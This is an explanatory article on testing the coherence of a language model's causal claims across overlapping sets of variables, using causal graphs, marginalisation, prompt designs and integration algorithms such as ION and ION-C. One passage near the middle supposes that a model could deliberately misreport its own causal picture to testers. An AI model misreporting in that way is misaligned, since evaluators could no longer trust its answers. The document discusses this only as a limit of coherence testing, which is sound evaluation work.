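# Testing whether a language model's causal claims are coherent across overlapping sets of variables

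## Causal graphs, overlapping questions and what coherence means

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. People routinely ask such programs about causes and effects, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, a tax would raise rents or smoking causes lung cancer. A causal claim is an answer about whether, in which direction or how strongly one variable affects another. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as how much a person smokes or whether it rained.

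Checking a causal claim directly usually takes an experiment, which for many questions is too expensive, unethical or impossible. But we can check a language model's causal claims against one another without an experiment. For example, we can ask it about smoking and tar in the lungs, then about tar and cancer, then about smoking and cancer. These sets of variables overlap, meaning they share at least one variable, so the answers constrain one another. The answers are coherent if a single causal model of the world could make them all true. If no causal model could, at least one answer is false. To apply this check, we need to define a causal model exactly, usually as a graph.

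### Graphs, interventions and confounding

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) includes one for a gas grill. Arrows run from the gas connection and the gas knob to the gas level, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame and the presence of meat to how well the meat is cooked. Each variable with incoming arrows has an equation. For example, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not).

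The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. The lack of an arrow from the knob to the meat means that the knob cooks the meat only through the gas and flame. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) argued that the real assumptions of a causal diagram are these negative claims.

Interventions give the arrows their causal meaning. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism alone. Suppose the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat comes out well done. If someone then forces the flame to low without touching the knob or the igniter, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because intervening on the flame cuts the arrows into it and changes only the flame and what lies downstream.

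Observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value can give very different probabilities for an outcome. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days each chance is 10%. An observer would find migraines on about 65% of her banana days and 12% of the rest. If she made herself eat a banana or go without, the chance of a migraine would be 26% either way. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, so all of the association is confounding, which is association between two variables that their effect on each other does not explain, typically from a common cause.

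The common cause is often not among the variables under discussion. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both are more common in hot weather. A graph over ice cream and crime alone has no dot for temperature, and a one-way arrow in either direction would be false. A mixed graph adds a two-headed arrow, ice cream ↔ crime, to show confounding by something outside the set. Two variables can have both a one-way and a two-headed arrow between them, if one affects the other and something else affects both. These graphs are called acyclic directed mixed graphs because the one-way arrows still may not form a loop. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, point out that infinitely many DAGs with hidden variables could underlie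 what an investigator observes, but there are only finitely many mixed graphs over a given set of variables, so a computer can search them.

### What a graph implies about data

Causal graphs also have statistical consequences, which the methods for checking compatibility rely on. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Judea Pearl's *Causality*, gives a standard example. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, which affects whether it is slippery.

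In the chain rain → wet → slippery, rain and slipperiness are associated, but if you already know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained tells you nothing more about how slippery it is. In the fork rain ← season → sprinkler, rain and sprinkler are associated, but not within any one season. In rain → wet ← sprinkler, rain and sprinkler are unrelated within a season, but knowing that the pavement is wet makes them associated. If you find the pavement wet and the sprinkler off, you have good reason to think it rained. Wet is a collider here, which means a variable where two arrowheads meet on a path.

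The d-separation rule covers all these cases. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. The same rule applies to mixed graphs, where it is called m-separation. Both heads of a two-headed arrow count when identifying colliders.

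The Markov condition links the graph to data. If a set of variables d-separates two others, those two are statistically independent once the set is known. In the pavement example, rain and sprinkler must therefore be independent within a season. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph requires. It can fail when effects cancel out. Pearl's 1995 paper opens with soil fumigants, which raise oat yields by killing eelworms but may also harm the oats directly. If the harm exactly equalled the benefit, fumigation and yield would be independent in the data even though fumigants affect yield by two routes.

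How seriously to take exact cancellation is partly a matter of taste. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, lists faithfulness among its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a methodological principle and reports their proof that in linear systems the exactly cancelling values have measure zero, so values drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never cancel. A language model might output the claims that fumigants kill eelworms, that eelworms cut yields, and that fumigants make no difference to yields. All three could be true of net effects if the causal paths cancelled exactly, but a test that assumes faithfulness would count them as a conflict.

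### Leaving variables out

Two causal questions about the same system seldom mention the same variables, so a comparison of the answers needs a rule for what a large graph implies about a small set. The textbook case is smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer. In the years before 1970, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell tell it, the tobacco industry argued that a genotype might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. Put that genotype into the graph along with the tar, and there are four arrows:

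- genotype → smoking
- genotype → cancer
- smoking → tar
- tar → cancer

There is no arrow from smoking to cancer. That absence is an assumption, which Pearl states openly: smoking acts on cancer only through tar.

This is the joint graph, the one that covers every variable in play. A marginal graph is what it implies about some of the variables when the rest are left out; the literature also calls it the latent projection. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) sets out the recipe for leaving out a single variable, *u*. Keep every arrow among the remaining variables, then add:

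- *a* → *b* wherever the graph has *a* → *u* → *b*
- *a* ↔ *b* wherever it has *a* ← *u* → *b*
- *a* ↔ *b* wherever it has *a* ↔ *u* → *b*

A collider, *a* → *u* ← *b*, adds no edge. Leaving out several variables means repeating the procedure for each one, and the order doesn't affect the result.

The genotype is a common cause of smoking and cancer, so leaving it out adds smoking ↔ cancer. The graph is then the chain smoking → tar → cancer with a two-headed arrow between its ends. Leaving out tar as well adds smoking → cancer, because tar was in the middle of the chain. The graph over the remaining two variables has both a one-way and a two-headed arrow.

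If we leave out smoking instead of tar, the last line of the recipe applies. The graph contains cancer ↔ smoking → tar, so we add a two-headed arrow between tar and cancer and keep the one-way arrow already there. Leaving out cancer adds no arrows, because no one-way arrow starts at cancer.

| Variables in the question | Marginal graph |
|---|---|
| Smoking, tar, cancer | smoking → tar → cancer, with smoking ↔ cancer |
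| Smoking, cancer | smoking → cancer, with smoking ↔ cancer |
| Tar, cancer | tar → cancer, with tar ↔ cancer |
| Smoking, tar | smoking → tar |

All four rows come from the same joint graph, but comparing them arrow by arrow would wrongly suggest that they contradict each other. The arrow smoking → cancer appears in one row and not in another. Tar and cancer are confounded when the question mentions only those two, but have no two-headed arrow between them once smoking is included. The statements "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking affects cancer only through tar" are compatible for the same reason.

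The marginal graph preserves the two properties that matter most here, d-separation and ancestry. Richardson and colleagues prove that it keeps exactly the d-separations that hold among the remaining variables in the original DAG. It also keeps their ancestry: a directed path leads from one remaining variable to another exactly when one did in the original DAG. *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018) notes the same property for a related family of graphs. DAGs alone are not enough, because leaving a variable out of a DAG can produce a structure that no DAG over the remaining variables represents.

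Mixed graphs lose some detail, because a single common cause of three variables produces the same three two-headed arrows as three separate causes that each affect a different pair. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) shows that ordinary mixed graphs cannot represent every marginal of a DAG, and proposes a larger class of graphs that can. Mixed graphs are still enough for questions about only effects and confounding between two variables at a time, because these questions don't depend on the lost detail.

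### Direct and total effects

The effect that disappeared between the rows of the table was a direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through any other variable in the set being considered. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on the set. If the set contains only smoking and cancer, the effect of smoking on cancer is direct because there is no other variable for it to pass through. If tar is added to the set, the effect becomes indirect, even though the underlying biology is the same.

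One variable has a direct effect on another if intervening on the first can still change the second while every other variable in the set is held fixed. In Pearl's graph, making people smoke more would change their cancer risk if tar were free to vary, but not if tar were held constant. The change when tar is free to vary is the total effect, which includes every route from one variable to the other and stays the same however many other variables the question mentions.

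Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a linear system one extra unit of smoking adds 0.5 units of tar, and one extra unit of tar adds 0.4 units of cancer risk. If smoking affects risk only through tar, its total effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Its direct effect is zero over all three variables and 0.2 over smoking and cancer alone. If smoking also harmed the lungs by a route that bypassed tar, adding a further 0.1 to risk, the total effect would be 0.3 and the three-variable direct effect 0.1. Total effects can be compared across sets of variables without adjustment, but direct effects depend on which variables are included, so they can differ between sets without being inconsistent.

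People rarely specify whether they mean the total or the direct effect when they ask everyday causal questions. "Does smoking affect cancer?" most naturally refers to the total effect, but if the question follows a list of variables that includes tar, a careful speaker might take it to mean the direct effect and answer no. Many apparent contradictions could come from this ambiguity alone.

### One causal model for all the answers

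A set of causal claims is coherent if at least one causal model could make them all true. The formal counterpart for graphs is compatibility, which holds when graphs over several sets of variables are all marginal graphs of one joint graph. The joint graph may contain variables that appear in none of the questions, such as the genotype, which is absent from every row of the table above.

Suppose a language model answers that smoking deposits tar, that tar causes cancer, and that smoking has no effect on cancer. Any joint graph that fits the first two answers has a directed path from smoking through tar to cancer, so its marginal graph over smoking and cancer must include the arrow that the third answer denies. Barring exact cancellation, no joint graph fits all three answers, so they are incoherent. The first two questions could not have exposed this without the third, because any answer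 to one is compatible with any answer to the other. With more variables, and answers about larger sets, nobody can check coherence by eye. Integration algorithms do this by finding every joint graph consistent with several graphs over overlapping variable sets.

Researchers built these methods for datasets. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) tested causal discovery algorithms, which infer causal graphs from data, by running the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the resulting graphs were compatible. Recently, *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) applied such tests to language models' claims about two variables at a time.

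If every claim in a set is true, the set is coherent, provided that each question means the same variables in the same population. Incoherence therefore shows that at least one claim is false, though not which one. Coherence is much weaker evidence, because false claims can also be coherent. For example, it is coherent to claim that crime makes the weather hotter, that hot weather increases ice cream sales, and that crime therefore increases ice cream sales. Faller and colleagues describe a procedure that is coherent by construction but worthless. It ranks the variables by some simple statistic, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a two-headed arrow between every two variables. Its graphs are compatible whatever subsets of variables it receives. A language model would also pass if it treated every variable as a cause of everything later in the alphabet, with confounding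 between every pair. Jahn and Janzing accordingly describe a good score as passing a sanity check, not as proof that the claims are correct.

Coherence also differs from repeatability, which is giving the same answer to the same question. A language model could give the three smoking answers above a hundred times in a row and be repeatable but incoherent. It could also give different answers in different sessions about which of two variables is the cause, while the answers within each session fit together. The conflict would appear only when the sessions were pooled.

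A calibrated speaker is right about 80% of the time on claims it makes with 80% confidence. Suppose a language model attaches a confidence of two thirds to each of the three smoking answers. The first two are true and the last is false, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this small sample, even though the three answers cannot all be true. The three confidence levels are consistent as probabilities, and the conflict arises only when someone treats the answers as one description of the world. A speaker who was 99% sure that crime heats the atmosphere would have the opposite fault, being coherent but poorly calibrated.

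Here, "world model" means any single causal picture that would explain a language model's answers, although the term can suggest more than a coherence test could establish. If the answers are coherent, at least one such picture exists, in the sense that a curve exists that passes through a set of points. Coherent answers don't show whether anything inside the language model corresponds to that picture. Incoherent answers don't settle the question either, because they could result from random variation, invention on the spot or deliberate misreporting, and even a system that did represent a single causal picture could deliberately misreport it.

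## Asking a model for causal claims that can be compared

Two answers can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. If one question asks whether a person smokes and another asks about a country's smoking rate, they concern different variables, and a conflict between the answers is the tester's error rather than evidence that the language model's claims are incoherent. The wording also determines which real conflicts the test can detect.

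### Fixing the variables

Each variable needs a definition, a unit, a population and a time span, and these should be the same in every prompt. Jahn and Janzing, for example, define literacy as the percentage of people aged 15 and above who can read and write a short statement about their everyday life. Dates matter because many variables affect each other. Illness lowers income and low income causes illness, so a model could correctly say that each causes the other. In an acyclic graph, those two answers would be a contradiction. If the prompt asks about income in 2015 and health in 2020, only income could be the cause.

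Causal questions can be ambiguous even when they are about simple objects. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, asked people how the parts of lamps, bicycles and other objects affect one another. The chimney of a kerosene lamp prevents smoke, but it is unclear whether it still does so after someone removes the fuel. The researchers' answer key treats "no" as correct because there is no smoke left to prevent, though the chimney still has the ability to prevent it. Of the four objects in their first experiment, participants did worst on the kerosene lamp.

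Familiar variables also carry the risk that a model will recall a memorised graph instead of reasoning its way to one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the two are hard to tell apart. Answers copied from one published diagram will fit together, so a model can pass a coherence test from memory. The paper tests models on random graphs built from CauseNet, a database of causal relations. A tester could similarly combine variables that no textbook diagram puts together. However, a model is more likely to guess about unfamiliar combinations, and incoherence there may not carry over to subjects that its training data covers well.

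### The form of the answer

The least demanding form is a causal order, a list of the variables with causes placed before their effects. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Order*, prefer asking for an order to asking for arrows. They imagine a perfect expert who knows the true graph but is asked about only two variables at a time. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, the expert will correctly say that there is a causal effect in all three pairs. An investigator who draws an arrow for each pair will then add one from smoking to cancer that the true graph lacks. They prove that the order recovered this way is always right, even when the arrows are not. In their simulations with six variables, graphs that respected the true order differed from the true graph by as many as 14 edges.

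The extra arrow is correct as a total effect, and a coherence test should treat answers about pairs as claims about total effects. Causal orders are also too permissive to make a good test. A single ordered list of all the variables cannot contain a contradiction, and separate judgements about which of two variables comes first can conflict only by forming a loop.

Yes-or-no questions about effects rule out more combinations of answers, because a "no" can conflict with a chain of "yes" answers. Susanti et al. (2025) give the model three options for each pair: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. "Causes" could mean a direct or a total effect, so it is safer to describe an intervention. Tatlidil and colleagues asked about total effects by asking whether one part would still do its job if someone removed another, and telling participants to count indirect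 stoppages. A model may still count the same small effect as a "yes" in one prompt and a "no" in another.

Confounding needs a separate question. In *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023), an expert chooses one of four answers for each pair of variables: no edge, an arrow in either direction, or a two-headed arrow. None of these would fit smoking and cancer in Pearl's example, which have both a one-way and a two-headed arrow between them. Jahn and Janzing avoid this problem by asking about the effect and the confounding separately. Leaving out confounding makes the questions easier to understand, but then the test can check only the one-way arrows.

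A model can also return a whole graph over three or four variables. The question then names the possible intermediate variables, so "direct effect" has a definite meaning. But the model can make each reply internally consistent, in which case a test can find only conflicts between replies. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), which discusses how researchers elicit causal beliefs from people, raises another objection, that graphs presuppose the beliefs have the form of a DAG. Asking for numerical answers requires the fewest assumptions, but the number of quantities needed to describe a network soon becomes unmanageable as the network grows.

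### How well models supply numbers

In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on effect sizes alone. They used seven published graphs with 4 to 13 variables, on subjects from food security to earthquakes. Other researchers had already estimated the coefficients for these graphs. For each variable, they gave the model the variable's direct causes, units and permitted ranges, and asked for a linear equation. They did 25 runs per graph.

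One reply they reproduce shows how a model can mishandle units. The prompt asked for yearly income, in units of $10,000, as a function of age and home ownership. The model gave the equation income = −10 + 1.5 × age + 8 × owner. By this equation, an 18-year-old who rents earns $170,000 a year, and each additional year of age adds $15,000. In its explanation, the model described that rate of growth as plausible for many careers. The researchers' software checks whether an equation can produce values outside the permitted range, but this equation would pass because the range ran from zero to $5 million.

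No model was best on every graph. One of their measures counts the variables whose causes the model ranked correctly by size of effect. On the four-variable food security graph, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.96 such variables per run, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.5, and Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. Sometimes there was no number to score, as when the software could not parse Llama 3.1 8B's equations for a graph about algal blooms.

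Their robustness checks are more relevant to coherence. In one, they added a false arrow to a graph about credit cards, from home ownership to spending. A model with accurate estimates of the true effects would give the false cause a coefficient near zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. But Gemini's error on relative effect sizes, where zero is perfect, rose from 1.00 to 1.37, while GPT-5.4's fell from 1.96 to 0.90. Another check added information about how the causes affect one another. This information doesn't change the direct effects in a linear causal model, yet most results got worse.

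The researchers also changed the stated units in a graph of urine chemistry from micromolar to nanomolar. This should not affect a coefficient when cause and effect are both concentrations in the same unit. GPT-5.4's average distance from the reference coefficients fell from 17.0 to 8.1, while the other models' distances changed by about 10% or less.

Numbers still have an advantage over yes-or-no answers because they let the model report a small effect as small. Stating every effect in standard deviations avoids most problems with units. But equations like these give direct effects, so a tester has to convert them to total effects before comparing different sets of variables.

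### Pairs, triples and larger sets

Asking people about pairs seems to work better than asking them for the whole graph. Tatlidil and colleagues had some participants answer a removal question about every pair of parts, while others drew all the arrows on a screen. In the first experiment, participants who answered the pair questions identified 75% of the true links, compared with 54% for those who drew the arrows. They also reported more of the possible false links, 18% compared with 12%.

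More hits and more false alarms could mean only that people said yes more readily. To separate this tendency from knowledge, the researchers used d′, which converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to z-scores and subtracts the second from the first. It was 2.14 for pair questions and 1.46 for drawing. In a second experiment, with ten objects of 5 to 12 parts, the scores were closer, at 0.92 and 0.67, and only three of the ten objects showed a significant difference when analyzed separately.

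The researchers guess that pair questions help because they make people consider links they would otherwise overlook. They also suggest that people may not store a fixed picture of how a thing works, and may instead build one in response to how they are asked. If language models do the same, mixing pair questions with whole graphs will produce extra conflicts, so it makes sense to score each format separately before combining them.

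The size of the sets also determines how much they can overlap. Two different pairs share at most one variable, so it usually takes three or more pair answers to produce a conflict. Two different triples can share two variables. With eight variables there are 56 triples, and each pair appears in six of them, so the model judges each pair six times, each time with a different third variable. The third variable can change whether there is a direct arrow between the two, but not which of them comes first in a causal chain. Vashishtha and colleagues use this repetition to take a vote on each direction. A coherence test should keep all six answers, because it measures how they disagree.

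Larger sets cover every pair of variables in fewer queries. For example, a tester could split the eight variables into four groups of two and ask for a graph over every combination of two groups. These six queries would cover all 28 pairs, but 24 of those pairs would appear in only one query, so the tester would have no second answer about them to compare.

### Fresh or shared context

A language model's context is the text it is given when it answers, including the earlier conversation. A tester can start a new conversation for each question or ask all the questions in the same one.

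Researchers who want a usable causal graph have good reason to show the model its earlier answers. *Causal Order* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Vashishtha and colleagues, reports that asking about each pair of variables separately leads to many cycles. One of its remedies is to list the directions already chosen with each new pair. For large graphs, where that list would be too long, a variant shows only the arrows that connect the current pair to its neighbours.

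Other prompts ask the model to resolve a conflict after it appears. If a model has answered that two factors affect each other, a prompt in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2024) tells it that the Bayesian network being built does not allow this and asks which effect is stronger. For longer cycles, the prompt in *CauTion* (2026) shows the model the cycle, lists the arrows in doubt, and asks which to reverse or delete.

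These prompts can give better graphs, but they remove the incoherence that a coherence test is supposed to measure. Instructing the model to avoid cycles removes it in advance. Asking first for a causal order, and then only about effects that follow that order, also removes it in advance, because no loop can arise. Jahn and Janzing do this for numerical claims.

Retries can hide a model's first estimate. When an equation could produce values outside the permitted range, Yamaoka and colleagues' software sent it back to the model with the reason. In one logged example from the earthquake graph, the model changed its coefficient for magnitude from 0.12 to 0.10, then 0.075, then 0.07, before the equation passed. Anyone who saw only the accepted equation would take 0.07 to be the model's estimate. If a test has to use retries, it should also record the first answer, and should preferably retry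 only for formatting errors.

A shared conversation costs less, keeps the definitions in view, and is closer to how people use these systems. Conflicts that survive in it are harder to excuse, since the model's earlier answers were in the context. But coherence is harder to achieve across fresh contexts, and therefore more informative. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) considers a crowd of experts who each answer questions about pairs of variables, and looks for the graph that best fits all the answers. A batch of fresh conversations yields the same kind of data, except that one model gave every answer, so the disagreements can't be explained by different experts knowing different things.

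Asking the questions both in fresh contexts and in a shared one is better than choosing one version. If the answers conflict only in fresh contexts, the model can make new answers consistent with earlier ones it sees, but it doesn't give consistent answers without seeing them.

### Repeats, rewordings and the number of queries

Asking each question once is not enough, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each word, and setting it to zero should in theory give the same output every time. Yamaoka and colleagues did this and still found large differences between runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which they suspect come from the providers' hardware and software.

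Repeating a question measures this kind of variation but not rewording noise, which is variation in a model's answers when the same question is worded differently. To measure rewording noise, a test needs several wordings, such as "Would raising X change Y?" and "Does Y depend on what happens to X?" The tester should also randomise which variable comes first, in case the model favours the first one mentioned. If the questions share a conversation, the tester should randomise their order too.

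The table gives the cost for eight variables, with three wordings and five repeats of each.

| Sets in the design | Queries, each asked once | With 3 wordings and 5 repeats | Sets that contain a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 420 | 1 |
| All triples | 56 | 840 | 6 |
| All sets of four | 70 | 1,050 | 15 |
| Six sets of four, built from couples | 6 | 90 | 1 or 3 |
| All eight variables at once | 1 | 15 | 1 |

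Pairs and triples together take 1,260 queries, or 2,520 if each is run in both fresh and shared contexts. Asking separately about confounding for each pair would add another 420. The number of queries grows quickly with the number of variables. At 15 answers per question, 20 variables would need 2,850 queries for their 190 pairs and 17,100 for their 1,140 triples. Even 15 answers give only a rough estimate. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the share of yeses in 15 independent answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

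A tester should keep the 15 raw answers and score each complete set of them, as well as the majority verdict, because majorities can create incoherence that no single set of answers contained. Suppose one wording gives the causal order income, health, schooling. Another gives health, schooling, income, and a third gives schooling, income, health. Each order is coherent, but by majority income comes before health, health before schooling, and schooling before income, which is a loop. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* filters a model's claims by consensus before using them, which is sensible when the aim is an accurate graph rather than a test of coherence.

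### Whether to supply data

A prompt can include data about the variables. Jahn and Janzing supply a table of correlations, and Susanti et al. propose adding a sample of rows from a dataset, since the full dataset is often too large to fit in the prompt. Data helps specify the population and the period, and it shows the model which associations its causal claims must account for. Some tests of numerical claims also require the correlations.

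Giving the model data changes what the test measures, because the answers then depend on how well the model interprets statistics as well as on what it learned in training. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that language models do badly on recent benchmarks that ask them to infer causal structure from statistical evidence. The task is also hard in principle, because several graphs can imply the same independences. In the paper's method, the model answers only simple questions about whether setting one variable changes another, and a separate program works out which graph best fits the answers.

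Supplied data can also make a model's answers agree when the model is only copying the table. If it reported each correlation as a causal effect of the same size, its answers would be steady across fresh conversations. Asking some of the questions without the data would show how much the answers depend on the data.

### Recovering claims from documents

All these designs ask the model explicit questions. In *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write 100 analytical documents on one topic and looked for causal structure in them. In their main example, the topic was how President Trump's deal-making might affect Japan's economy after 2026.

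A language model then listed the events in each document. The same event appeared under many names, such as "reintroduce tariffs on major trading partners" and "maintain or expand tariffs", so the researchers grouped similar phrases automatically and had a model name each group. This left 30 events. They recorded which events each document mentioned in a table of zeros and ones, then ran three standard causal discovery algorithms on it. One algorithm produced a chain from technology restrictions, through more local sourcing in US defence procurement, to Japanese investment in the American car industry. The other two produced the same broad groupings but oriented some of the arrows differently.

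An advantage of this method is that the tester doesn't choose the variables or suggest them to the model. But the table records only whether a document mentions an event, not the order of events or any explicit statement that one caused another. An arrow therefore reflects which events the model tends to write about together. Kameyama and colleagues acknowledge that grouping phrases can also merge different events or leave one event split in two. Their final list still has separate entries for stricter export controls on China that affect Japanese businesses and for tighter US export controls on China focused on technology.

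The method also produces one graph per topic, so a comparison requires running it on a second topic that includes some of the same events. Even then, a conflict between the two graphs could come from the grouping or the discovery algorithm as easily as from the language model.

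## Checking whether one causal graph can fit all the answers

After collecting the model's answers, the tester needs to know whether any joint graph fits all of them. An integration algorithm can settle this only if it always finds such a graph when one exists.

### Three answers that cannot all be true

Suppose a tester asks a language model about smoking, tar in the lungs, mutations in lung cells and lung cancer, in three separate conversations. The model answers:

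- Query 1 (smoking, tar, cancer): smoking affects cancer only through tar, and there is no confounding.
- Query 2 (smoking, mutations, cancer): smoking affects cancer only through mutations, and there is no confounding.
- Query 3 (tar, mutations): neither affects the other.

The first answer is the graph smoking → tar → cancer, and the second is smoking → mutations → cancer. Now take any directed path from smoking to cancer in a joint graph. By the first answer it passes through tar, and by the second it passes through mutations. Tar and mutations therefore lie on the same path, with one of them before the other. That leaves two joint graphs:

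- smoking → tar → mutations → cancer
- smoking → mutations → tar → cancer

Adding an arrow to either graph would contradict one of the answers. In the first graph, for example, an arrow directly from tar to cancer would create a path that bypasses mutations. In each graph, either tar affects mutations or mutations affect tar, so the third answer contradicts both graphs and the three answers are incoherent.

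Any two of the answers are compatible, though, so comparing them two at a time would not reveal the problem. The answers to queries 1 and 3 fit a graph in which smoking causes cancer through tar and also causes mutations that have no further effect. The answers to queries 2 and 3 fit the same graph with tar and mutations swapped.

Asking about pairs of variables wouldn't reveal the conflict either. The model could say that smoking affects tar, mutations and cancer, that tar and mutations each affect cancer, and that tar and mutations don't affect each other. These answers fit a graph in which smoking causes cancer by two separate routes. The conflict comes from the word "only", and a claim with "only" requires a question about at least three variables.

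Nair, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) give the first two queries in *ION-C*, with letters in place of the variable names. The two graphs, they point out, establish a direct link between two variables that no dataset has measured together, and the third query tests that link.

### ION, step by step

*Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables* (Tillman, Danks and Glymour, 2008) presents an algorithm called Integration of Overlapping Networks (ION). ION takes one causal graph per dataset, where the datasets share some but not all variables, and returns every graph over all the variables that is consistent with those input graphs. Models of the American and British economies, for example, overlap only partly because the two countries record their finances differently. An investigator can also write expert knowledge into the input graphs, so one could encode a language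 model's answers the same way.

The input graphs are partial ancestral graphs, or PAGs. Each end of an edge in a PAG has an arrowhead, a plain tail or a circle, and a circle means that the evidence leaves that end undecided. On the first two smoking queries, ION would work like this:

1. Draw an edge between every two variables, with circles at both ends. Four variables give six edges.
2. Transfer what the inputs settle. Neither input has an edge between smoking and cancer, so that edge goes. Four others get directions: smoking → tar, smoking → mutations, tar → cancer and mutations → cancer. Only the edge between tar and mutations is still undecided. Standard rules then fill in any further arrowheads or tails that these changes force.
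3. List the paths that the inputs forbid. In the first input, tar d-separates smoking from cancer, so no path between them may stay open given tar. But smoking → mutations → cancer is open. In the same way, the second input forbids smoking → tar → cancer.
4. Find every minimal hitting set, meaning a set of changes that blocks all the forbidden paths and has no change to spare. Here ION has to delete one arrow from each of the two paths, which it can do in four ways.
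5. Discard any result that contradicts an input. Deleting both arrows out of smoking would leave it connected to nothing, and deleting both arrows into cancer would do the same to cancer, yet the inputs say that the two are associated. The other two combinations each leave a chain with the undecided edge in the middle. That edge has to point along the chain, since otherwise it would create a collider and make smoking and cancer independent.
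6. Try deleting more edges from the surviving graphs, and keep any result that still agrees with the inputs. Here every deletion breaks the chain, so nothing new turns up.

The output is the same two graphs as before. If the tester enters the third answer as the absence of an edge between tar and mutations, step 2 removes the middle link of both chains. All four combinations then fail at step 5, and ION returns no graphs.

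The inputs can also determine the joint graph completely. Tillman and colleagues split a real dataset on IQ, brain anatomy, sex and genotype into two overlapping sets of variables. ION returned a single graph, identical to the one that FCI, a standard causal discovery algorithm, produced from all the variables at once.

### What an empty result proves

Tillman and colleagues prove that ION is sound, meaning that every graph it returns has all the d-separations and d-connections of every input. (Two variables are d-connected if they are not d-separated.) They also prove that it is complete, meaning that it returns every PAG over all the variables that has those d-separations and d-connections.

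If a search is sound, any graph it returns proves that the inputs fit together. The search must also be complete before a tester can conclude from a failed search that no graph exists, because an incomplete search may miss a graph that fits. Many causal discovery methods improve one candidate graph step by step and never check most of the others, so their failure to find a fit would not prove that none exists.

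ION's theoretical guarantee covers d-separation and d-connection, but not the direction of the arrows. If one input has smoking → tar and another has tar → smoking, both graphs imply the same association, and ION ignores the conflicting directions. Tillman and colleagues list this as an open problem. A language model could therefore contradict itself about which variable causes the other and ION might still return a graph, so a tester who uses ION should compare the directions separately.

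The other drawback is the amount of computation required. Finding all the minimal hitting sets is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the number of operations grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Tillman and colleagues ran their simulations on graphs of four and six variables.

### The same problem as a list of rules

Nair and colleagues rewrote the problem in answer set programming. In this style of programming, the user writes down the rules that a solution must obey, and a general-purpose solver finds every solution. ION-C needs only about a dozen rules. In words, the main ones are:

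- Any set of arrows over all the variables is a candidate, as long as it contains no loop.
- If an input has an arrow from *X* to *Y*, the joint graph must have either that arrow or a directed path from *X* to *Y* whose middle variables are all absent from that input.
- If an input has no edge between *X* and *Y*, the joint graph may not connect them in that way, and may not give them a common cause that is absent from that input.

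The smoking example depends mostly on the second rule. Mutations are absent from query 1, so the arrow smoking → tar in that answer can stand for smoking → mutations → tar. But no arrow in that answer can stand for a path through tar, because query 1 includes tar.

ION-C treats the arrow directions in its inputs as constraints. If one input has smoking → tar and another has the reverse, any joint graph would need a directed path each way, which makes a loop, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This makes ION-C clearly better than ION for testing coherence. However, its solutions are DAGs over the named variables only, so they can't include Pearl's genotype, which no query mentions. If a model's answers keep citing unnamed common causes, the test needs a method that allows two-headed arrows in the joint graph.

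Nair and colleagues tested ION-C on random graphs of 6 to 25 variables. They used 234 combinations of size, density, number of input graphs and overlap, with 100 graphs for each and a limit of four hours per graph. ION-C finished at least 95 of the 100 graphs in 153 combinations. It finished every graph with eight variables but ran out of time on most dense graphs with 15 or more. Running times also varied widely within one batch of sparse 15-variable graphs, where half took less than 1.41 seconds and one took more than 3.6 hours.

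Answers about pairs of variables are much easier to check. Jahn and Janzing combine the answers for all the pairs into one mixed graph, which they call the statement graph, and prove that the answers are compatible exactly when this graph meets a certain condition. Checking that condition doesn't require searching over joint graphs.

### Why little overlap makes a weak test

The number of joint graphs consistent with the inputs depends mostly on how many variables the inputs share. For their densest eight-variable graphs, Nair and colleagues gave ION-C two input graphs of equal size.

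| Variables in each input graph | Variables the two share | Median number of joint graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 25,648 |
| 6 | 4 | 161 |
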